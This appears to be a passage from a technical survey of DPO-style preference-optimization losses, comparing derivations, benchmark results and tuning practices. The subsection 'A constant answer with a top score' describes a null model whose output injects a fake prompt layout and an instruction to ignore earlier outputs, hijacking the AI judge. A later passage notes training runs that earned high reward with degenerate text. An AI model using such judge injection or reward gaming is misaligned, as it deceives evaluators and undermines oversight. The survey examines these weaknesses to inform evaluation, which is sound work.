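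Once the search for a variant has become a search for a curve, one can automate it. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write candidate losses as computer code. For each valid candidate they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, scored it on MT-Bench and reported the score back to GPT-4, which then proposed the next one. After about 100 candidates they selected a loss they named DiscoPOP:

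$$f(z) = \big(1 - \sigma(z/\tau)\big)\,\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\, e^{-z}$$

DiscoPOP's loss is mostly the logistic loss for pairs the model ranks wrongly and mostly the exponential loss for pairs it ranks correctly, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it switches between them. At a margin of zero, the logistic loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1. If $\tau$ is below about 0.1, DiscoPOP's loss therefore rises as a pair passes from wrong to right, and training can get stuck on the wrong side. Tang and colleagues had explicitly required that $f$ slope downwards at zero. DiscoPOP still performed competitively with DPO in Lu and colleagues' tests, which fits the finding that the exact shape of the loss matters little. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a search that needs less compute, which optimizes the loss on simulated control tasks and then transfers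 it to language models.

### Changes to the data, the reference model and the margins

Most other variants keep DPO's loss curve and change its inputs. *RainbowPO* (2024) breaks methods down into these changes, and describes ORPO, for example, as combining an SFT term with length normalization and no reference model.

Some variants change the data format, as KTO does. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts answers to different prompts as well as answers to the same one. Others replace the binary preference label with a probability. If DPO's loss counts a pair as 80% in favour of one answer and 20% in favour of the other, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = 0.8$, at a gap of about 14 when $\beta = 0.1$. The gap then has a finite target, as in IPO, but the target depends on how clear the preference is. The difficulty is obtaining the probabilities. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between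 Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, September 2026) proposed training a separate preference model and distilling its probabilities into the policy. This keeps training offline but again requires the kind of extra model that DPO was designed to remove.

Other variants change the reference model or how distance from it is measured. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), first used for machine translation, drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. Unlike SimPO, it compares total log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, its preference term for the example pair is only 0.13, because the chosen answer is short and so has a much higher total. Raheja and Pochhi describe MRPO, which instead averages over several reference models. Other methods keep a single reference model but replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance, which affects whether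 the model concentrates on a few good answers or keeps a wider range.

R-DPO adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to DPO's margin to correct for a known bias toward long answers. This term raises the margin when the longer answer won, which gives the pair less influence on training, and lowers it when the shorter answer won, which gives the pair more. In the example, where the shorter answer won, setting $\alpha = 0.05$ lowers the margin from 0.4 to −0.6 and raises the pair's weight from 0.40 to 0.65.

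### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues distinguish pairwise from pointwise losses, a distinction that earlier papers had rarely discussed. A pairwise loss, such as that of DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO, depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer, so it raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's regardless of the gap between them. Their pointwise examples include Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. KTO is not on their list, but it is also pointwise by construction. With the reference point at zero and equal weights, its loss on a pair split into two separate examples is the same as APO-Zero's apart from a constant.

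The difference shows when both answers become less likely together, a frequent side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. If both log-probabilities in the example fall by 4, to −44 and −64, the gap is still 4, so DPO's loss stays at 0.51 and IPO's at 1.0. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to a DPO-like loss, which pull the chosen answer's change towards $+1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected answer's towards $-1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, its loss rises from 18 to 50.

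A pointwise loss does not by itself prevent the drift, however. KTO's loss rises from 0.45 to 0.55 for the chosen answer and falls from 0.45 to 0.35 for the rejected one. The total barely changes because the logistic function is almost a straight line at such small margins.

Pointwise losses also lack the cancellation of $\beta \log Z(x)$ that DPO's derivation depends on. They score each answer separately, so the term remains, and the same $\Delta$ can indicate a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. KTO's reference point cannot correct for this prompt by prompt, because in practice a single estimate is used for the whole batch.

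### Rankings and reasoning steps

The remaining variants change the unit the loss applies to. Many datasets, such as UltraFeedback, have more than two answers per prompt. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to complete rankings by treating a ranking as the result of repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining answers. With a loss based on this model, training can use all the answers to a prompt at once. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that rankings of three or more answers can also reveal whether the raters fall into groups with different tastes, which comparisons of two answers cannot.

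Other researchers train on units smaller than a whole answer. A long solution may go wrong at a single step, but DPO's loss lowers the probability of the whole text, including the correct steps before the mistake. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, applies KTO to "atomic reasoning transitions". KTO suits this because each step can be labelled good or bad without needing a matching step for comparison.

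## What the papers proposing variants measured

A derivation shows what a loss favours, but experiments are needed to test whether a model trained with it gives better answers. By mid-2024, a common experimental design had emerged in the papers proposing variants. Researchers took an open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained one copy with each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset also used to train Zephyr, and had a version of GPT-4 judge the answers.

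Meng and colleagues describe this design in detail and encourage others to adopt it. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on dialogues and then trained it on UltraFeedback's pairs, as Zephyr's developers had. In the Instruct set-up, they started from the chat model that Mistral or Meta had released and kept only UltraFeedback's prompts. The starting model wrote five new answers to each prompt, so the data were on-policy when training began, and a small reward model called PairRM picked the best and worst answers as the pair.

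The trained models then answer questions from up to three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Task of the AI judge | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805, from five datasets | Pick the better of two answers | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problems | Pick the better of two answers | An early GPT-4 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Grade one answer from 1 to 10 | None |

The methods score almost the same on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the nine methods that Meng and colleagues applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct scored between 6.7 and 7.0, and the starting model scored 6.9. The differences are larger on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates, about what a sample of 805 questions would produce by itself, so these figures probably don't include the variation between repeated training runs.

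### The reported gains

The IPO paper contains no such experiment. In their abstract, Azar and colleagues claim superiority to DPO only "on some illustrative examples", the toy problems described above.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO more widely, on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models but not on the Pythia models. Its advantage on the Llama models was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. People who compared the outputs favoured KTO over DPO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did.

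KTO's largest gain over DPO came when Zephyr's SFT model was trained on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. This result doesn't depend on an AI judge, because each problem has a known answer. On tests of general knowledge and coding, KTO led by less than one point.

The main claim for ORPO rests on a comparison with models trained by other groups. Hong and colleagues report that Mistral 7B trained with ORPO won 12.20% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr scored 10.99% on the public leaderboard. Each figure has a standard error of about one point. The ORPO model was trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. When trained on the ordinary version, it scored 11.33%, only 0.34 points above Zephyr.

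Hong and colleagues' own DPO models did much worse. On Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, DPO scored 0.78% and ORPO 6.35%. On Llama 2 7B, DPO produced "outputs that could not be evaluated", which they count in ORPO's favour. But they had trained DPO for three epochs at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the rate used for Zephyr. The Allen Institute had already used DPO successfully on Llama 2 to make Tülu 2, so the failure was probably due more to the training settings than to DPO itself.

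In a test on small models, ORPO's advantage over DPO depended on model size. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with a reward model as judge, ORPO won 71% of comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters but only 42% at 125 million.

SimPO has the most systematic evidence of the four. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, from Meng and colleagues' experiments:

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
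|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

In the SimPO paper's experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. IPO, KTO and ORPO had each been presented as an improvement on DPO, but all three scored below it on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. Their results against DPO on Arena-Hard were mixed.

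Better data made a bigger difference than the choice between DPO and SimPO. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to label the answers for Llama 3 Instruct, DPO's score rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. SimPO's rose to 53.7%, but both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%. In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert also observed that results normally differ less between loss functions than between popular datasets.

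### Long answers and the length correction

AI judges tend to prefer long answers, so a method can raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate. It uses a regression to estimate how much the difference in length affects the judge's choice and to predict the win rate for answers of equal length.

Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. On Mistral Instruct, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO, 28.8% against 24.9%, but its answers were 80% longer. After the correction, DPO led by 26.8% to 23.8%. Arena-Hard had no length penalty in these tests, and there CPO even beat SimPO, by 22.6% to 21.0%, with answers about 50% longer.

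Length explains only part of SimPO's lead over DPO. On Mistral Base, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's, and correcting for length reduced its lead from 8.3 to 6.4 points. On Llama 3 Instruct, its answers were slightly shorter, and the correction increased its lead from 2.6 to 4.4 points.

### A constant answer with a top score

Length is not the only weakness of these judges. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gives the same answer to every question, whatever the question is. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it outscored the best verified models of the time on all three benchmarks:

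| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The trick exploits the way a benchmark pastes answers into the judge's prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, the null model's answer imitates the layout of that prompt, with a command to ignore the outputs above, a fake instruction ("Output nothing") and two empty answers. The judge compares these instead of the real answers, finds them identical and picks the first, which is labelled so that choosing it counts as a win for the null model. This text alone reached 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues gained the remaining ten points by adding a string of odd-looking tokens, found by random search without access to the benchmark's questions.

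The length correction raised the cheat's win rate because its output was short. Before the correction, the version without the token string had a win rate of only 59.5%.

Nothing suggests that researchers working on DPO variants cheated in this way, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a text by accident. Answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a useful answer, but it is little help in judging whether a five-point gap between two ordinary models is real. In a more everyday example from Lambert, his group's PPO models scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

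Meng and colleagues checked their best model against human judgement. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with SimPO and submitted it to Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. SimPO moved the model up from 36th to 25th place, the best rank for any model under 10 billion parameters. This shows that human users also preferred the trained model to the original, but not that they would have preferred it to one trained with DPO, because only the SimPO model was submitted. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO raised Gemma's score from 51.1% to 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version, while DPO raised it to 67.8%.

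### How well the baselines were tuned

A new method can also look good because its inventors put more effort into tuning it than its rivals. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B with DPO at several values of the tuning parameter $\beta$. The training curves looked similar, but MT-Bench scores varied sharply, and some values left the model worse than before preference training.

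Meng and colleagues warn that earlier papers may have under-tuned their baselines, and they published the ranges they searched. For each method they tried four learning rates, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and several values of its own settings. They trained ORPO from an SFT model because it did better that way. For Llama 3 Base, they chose the sampling temperature that suited DPO and used it for every method. They also thank one of KTO's inventors for advice on training KTO models, and CPO's first author for helping check the CPO runs.

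Even so, the published ranges allow 48 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO and only 12 for DPO. Picking the best of more runs tends to give a higher score by luck alone. But R-DPO also had 48 combinations, and its length-controlled win rate averaged less than one point above DPO's.

KTO had a different disadvantage, a low learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$, five times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried. Meng and colleagues may not have known this advice, because it comes from a version of the KTO paper that covers Qwen2.5, a model released after SimPO was first published. In their own main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for all methods, which if anything made KTO perform worse.

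Results for the same method can differ greatly between papers. Ethayarajh et al. and Meng et al. both trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback after SFT and tested it on GSM8K. ORPO lowered the score from 39.0% to 36.5% in the first paper but raised it from 28.1% to 42.2% in the second. The two groups used different optimizers and test prompts, among other differences. KTO's lead over DPO on the same test was more consistent, at 13.5 points in the first paper and 16.8 in the second.

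### Losses in mathematics

Chat benchmarks can also miss damage to other abilities. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7% of GSM8K mathematics problems before preference training. This fell to 49.8% after DPO, 50.7% after SimPO and 64.6% after ORPO. Of the five methods in the table of win rates, ORPO gave this model the lowest score on AlpacaEval 2 but the highest in mathematics.

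After users complained about the released SimPO models, Meng and colleagues repeated the training on the ArmoRM-labelled data at three learning rates. They used a different GSM8K prompt, without worked examples, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
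| SimPO, rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, rate $10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. Anyone who tuned on AlpacaEval 2 alone would choose the highest rate and miss the drop in mathematics. Adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss recovered about 8 points on GSM8K but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

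This damage doesn't always occur. Gemma 2 9B gained over 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 with SimPO and solved as many GSM8K problems as before. Meng and colleagues could not explain why the two models' results differed so much.

### The same experiment in 2026

Researchers still use this design. Liao and colleagues propose RMiPO, which replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one that varies from pair to pair. The margin is smaller when the prompt, and not just the general popularity of a phrase, makes the chosen answer much more likely than the rejected one. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback in the same Base and Instruct set-ups, then tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. They also ran broader capability tests and a separate safety experiment. They report better results than earlier methods, with at least 15% less training overhead.

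*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removes the most common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from DPO's sum of log-probabilities, on the reasoning that they appear in both answers and give little information about which is better. The paper tests this on Llama 3 8B Instruct (April 2024) and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (September 2024), using AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

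On Qwen2.5, the paper's method scored 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 53.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 49.7% and 52.1% for DPO. The stated uncertainty was about half a point on each score. SimPO scored below DPO on both benchmarks, with 47.8% and 51.6%, although it had beaten DPO in every set-up in its own paper.

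## Controlled comparisons among the variants

To learn how much a variant's loss function contributes to its score, researchers have to train the same model on the same data with many losses and tune each equally carefully. Several groups have tried this since 2024, although two of them also introduced a variant of their own.

### The first comparisons

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, built pairs of correct and incorrect solution steps to improve mathematical reasoning. They took the correct steps from GSM8K's training problems and made the rejected ones by replacing the digits with random digits. They then trained Falcon2-11B, an open model, with four methods, tuning each method separately. On the test problems, DPO scored 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. SFT alone reached 55.4%, so neither ORPO nor KTO improved on it. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard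 error of about 1.4 points, so DPO's lead over IPO could be chance. The pairs are also unusual because the two steps have the same length and differ only in their digits.

Lahlou and colleagues saw their result as confirming that of *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), which compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral 7B using a wide range of reasoning, mathematics and question-answering tests. Saeidi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SFT is needed first. Their DPO model scored 36.0% in mathematics without SFT and 30.6% with it. Skipping SFT had been disastrous for Zephyr, but that result came from MT-Bench, which requires a model to hold a conversation, while most of the tests here only require it to pick an option or continue from worked examples. The comparison covered one model size and a single value of $\beta$, with no repeated runs.

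Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on tuning in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They asked which method does well for users who can do only a few training runs. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on a safety dataset, and had a reward model score its answers to prompts from a different dataset. They compared DPO, SimPO and their own length-normalized version of DPO, called LN-DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer.

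At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly. SimPO's mean score was 2.7% above DPO's, with answers 23% shorter, and in direct comparisons SimPO won 51.1% and DPO 47.5%. The gap was wider between less well-tuned models. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the 75th-percentile run of each method, DPO won only 44.3% against SimPO. This suggests that DPO is harder to tune, but the percentile depends on which settings are searched. They tried 24 combinations of SimPO's two method-specific settings and five values of $\beta$ for DPO. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours, and to limit compute, the researchers used an older, small reward model as the only judge.

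### Adding components one at a time

Length normalization also did well in *RainbowPO*, which added the components of existing variants to DPO one by one. The paper trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of the model's own answers and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B as judges. The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points, averaged over both judges and over raw and length-controlled rates.

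| Component | Known from | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | ORPO, SimPO | +1.76 | |
| Mixed reference | New | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | MallowsPO | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling of the pairs | RSO | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Fixed margin | SimPO | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss | IPO | −1.21 | |
| SFT term | CPO, ORPO | | −2.26 |

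Most of these changes are small compared with the standard errors of the win rates, which are about 0.8 points with the length correction and 1.5 points without it.

SimPO trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed margin, while length-normalized DPO trains it to favor the chosen answer by more than the reference model does. RainbowPO's mixed reference sets the required margin to a weighted average of the two. For the example pair from the earlier sections, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expression inside the logistic function is −1.5 under SimPO and +0.3 under length-normalized DPO, so an equal mix gives −0.6.

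The full RainbowPO method combines length normalization, the mixed reference and contextual scaling, which adjusts a pair's margin according to how predictable the two answers are under the reference model. After one pass over the data, its length-controlled win rate was 48.1%, compared with 48.0% for SimPO and 38.0% for DPO. KTO (35.6%), IPO (34.8%) and ORPO (22.9%) did worse than DPO. After three passes, RainbowPO reached 51.7%, SimPO 48.4% and DPO 43.7%.

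The team chose its settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2 and reports its gain on the same benchmark, so some of that 3.3-point lead over SimPO probably comes from selection. Ordinary tuning also mattered about as much as new components. DPO's score rose 1.8 points, from 41.9% in the component tests to 43.7% in the final comparison, after the team adjusted its settings further. Length normalization had added 2.4 points on the same measure.

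### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the most careful of these comparisons. They tested four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). For each loss, they tried at least six values of $\beta$, usually with three or four learning rates, and compared the best results. The work took about 651 GPU-days.

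Moving ORPO's preference term to a second stage, after SFT, raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. In a later set-up, tuning the added coefficient $\beta$ brought another 3.5 points. The main results labelled "ORPO" therefore come from a modified version that performs better than the method Hong and colleagues published.

The main results include summaries of Reddit posts, technical questions from Arena-Hard, and an average over six mathematics tests. All figures are percentages.

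| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, two-stage | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
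| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Any of the eight losses gives most of the available improvement. For the 14B model, preference training added 7 to 9 points in mathematics, and the choice of loss changed the result by at most 2 points. The methods performed almost equally on summaries, and the 3B model's results on chat questions were also too close to rank the methods. But every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on Arena-Hard at 8B, in mathematics at 14B, and on both chat benchmarks with Mistral 7B.

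Losses differ in more than one respect, so the cleanest comparisons keep the score for each answer fixed and change only how the loss uses it. ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds of an answer as its score, and the pairwise ORPO leads by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison with scores from two other variants, AlphaPO and f-DPO. In mathematics at 14B, the pairwise version won by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's score and by 0.9 with f-DPO's. At 7B, both gaps were only about 0.3 points.

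They also report a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the eight methods into two groups of four would separate them this well. There are 70 such divisions, so the result at 8B, $p = 0.014$, is 1 in 70, the lowest value the test can give. It confirms that the separation was complete, but eight losses are a small sample for generalizing about two types.

The proposed explanation is that some prompts attract high scores for all answers and others attract low scores. This offset cancels in a pairwise loss, which uses only the difference between two scores. A pointwise loss trains the model to remove the offset, which takes up capacity that could have been used on harder pairs. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones neither loss helps much, so the difference between them should appear only at intermediate difficulty. This fits the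 results and a simulation with tiny networks, but it is hard to refute because the main experiments don't measure difficulty separately from the results it is meant to explain.

The chat results rely on GPT judges, a common weakness, but the mathematics tests do not. SimPO was tuned less than the other methods at 8B, with only one learning rate, and still had the highest Arena-Hard score. DPO did best at $\beta = 0.003$ on chat questions with the 8B model and at 0.05 or 0.1 in mathematics. A comparison that fixes $\beta$ at the customary 0.1 can therefore leave DPO far from its best, depending on the task.

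### Google's 3,500 runs

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covers far more methods on a much smaller model. The group, mostly from Google Research, counts seventeen algorithms, though its table of win rates lists eighteen. About half are reinforcement learning or sampling methods. The group trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It tuned every algorithm equally, trying three values for each of three settings, and the project took more than 3,500 runs.

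A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the answers of each trained model with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates, in per cent:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

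Spangher and colleagues name IPO and DPO among the consistently best algorithms, but IPO was among the best only on the summarization task. On the other task, it won 51% of comparisons with the SFT model, which is no better than chance. GPO shows the same pattern.

DPO was strong on both tasks, but Google's version collected new preferences during training, an advantage it shared with the reinforcement learning algorithms. Most people use the name DPO for an offline method. The $\beta$ in Google's version must also work differently from the one in the published loss, because the best value on both versions of the summary task was 0, which would make the published loss constant and stop the model from learning.

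The win rates are imprecise. With 200 prompts, each has a standard error of about 3.3 points, large enough to leave the order of GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE uncertain. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of comparisons, so DPO's 69% would mean it was better on nearly every prompt. The mistakes are more likely systematic. The judge belongs to the same family as the 2-billion-parameter reward model used in training, and both may well favor text that people would not. Some runs did earn high rewards with bad text, and one example of poor output repeats the fragment "increa" about a hundred times.

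### Twenty methods and no significant winner

The strongest claim that the variants make no difference comes from Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, published in March 2026. Li wrote a framework called OXRL in which 51 algorithms share the same code except for the loss, and used it to train a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. Training used pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and the test was GSM8K, so no AI judge was involved. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher and eight lower:

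| Method | Mean score, % | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | <0.0001 |

Nineteen comparisons at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false positive on average. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026, and only SimPO then differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes in the abstract that changes to the loss "yield negligible gains".

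That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment could not have detected gains of a useful size. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a typical variant would have had to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. A true gain of 1 point would almost always have gone undetected. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but even ORPO's 4.1-point difference did not pass the threshold. Many papers on DPO variants claim improvements of 2 to 5 points, which this test can neither confirm nor rule out.

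A bug in the code makes the statistics even harder to interpret. Different random seeds should change the order of the training data, but OXRL never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles it, so many supposedly separate runs were exact copies. Li discovered this afterwards and discloses it. In the study of 20 methods, 12 ended with identical losses in all five runs. Identical models should give identical answers under the deterministic decoding that Li used, but the reported accuracy still varies across runs for every method, with a spread of 0.6 to 5.1 points. The paper doesn't explain this spread, and the p-values depend on it.

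After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three real seeds each. DPO scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, and IPO between 52.0% and 52.5%. Every IPO run beat every DPO run by at least 2.4 points. This is better evidence than the original test, and it suggests that IPO has a modest but real advantage on this task, at least at the default settings.

The fault also affects Li's ranking of what matters in post-training. Li estimates that model scale is worth about 50 points on GSM8K, the type of training about 10, online rather than offline training about 9, and the loss function about 1. The estimate for online training comes from a form of GRPO that scored 58.0% at 1.5B, compared with 49.1% for DPO. The estimate for the loss function matches the spread between DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B, which was 1.2 points in the faulty runs but 3.2 in the repeated runs. Both spreads exclude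 SimPO. The Qwen models already differed by 56 points between 0.5B and 7B before Li trained them, so most of the scale effect comes from pretraining. The order of the ranking is plausible, but the estimate for the loss function should be larger.

Five of the methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by about 0.5 on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Li infers that the algorithm matters only on the task the models were trained for. But on the general tests, no trained model moved more than 0.3 points from its starting average, so the methods could not have differed much there.

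### SimPO from last place to first

SimPO probably did poorly at 1.5B because Li set $\beta$ too low. Li ran it with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, describing the settings as each method's published defaults, but Meng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2 or more. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 20 for mathematics on larger models from the same Qwen2.5 family, and got their best results with 20.

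A $\beta$ that suits DPO is far too small for SimPO, because SimPO applies it to the average log-probability per token instead of a sum over tokens. With a margin of 0.5 and $\beta = 2$, the chosen answer meets the margin when its average is 0.25 above the rejected answer's. At $\beta = 0.1$ it has to be 5 above, which is far more than the gap in ordinary pairs. Every pair then has a gradient weight of about 0.6, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly, so SimPO loses the weighting by difficulty that Rafailov and colleagues found essential in DPO.

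Li nevertheless reports that SimPO, with the same settings, rose from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B. The 7B ranking changes with the rule for reading answers. Li's main figures use a strict rule that requires a particular format, but the paper also gives results under a more flexible one:

| Method at 7B | Strict, % | Flexible, % |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
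| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under the flexible rule DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal but attributes it mainly to scale.

The 7B runs also differed in method, because Li trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) instead of the whole model. Li checked the effect of this by trying both approaches at 3B and found little difference, but the 3B model is a poor control. Before training, it scored 62.9% under the flexible rule and 10.7% under the strict one, so strict scores at that size mostly reflect whether the model followed the format. Li also did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seeds, so there is in effect one run per method. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that rankings change with scale, though they may well do so, as the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues also suggest.

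### Agreements, conflicts and the limit of scale

SimPO's results look contradictory across these studies until one separates them by the kind of test:

| Study | Model | Scored by | SimPO minus DPO, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 14B | Reward model | +3.6 |
| *RainbowPO*, three passes | Llama 3 8B | AI judge | +4.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AI judge | +2.5 |
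| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Correct answers | −1.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Correct answers | −1.3 |
| Li | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct answers, strict | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen2.5 7B | Correct answers, strict | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen2.5 7B | Correct answers, flexible | −4.0 |

SimPO leads whenever a model judges the answers, and DPO leads in mathematics with one exception, which depends on the answer format. Meng and colleagues similarly found that mathematics scores dropped after SimPO training. The split could mean that SimPO teaches a style that judge models like, or that length normalization helps more with long chat answers than with solutions to mathematics problems. None of these studies tests the two explanations against each other.

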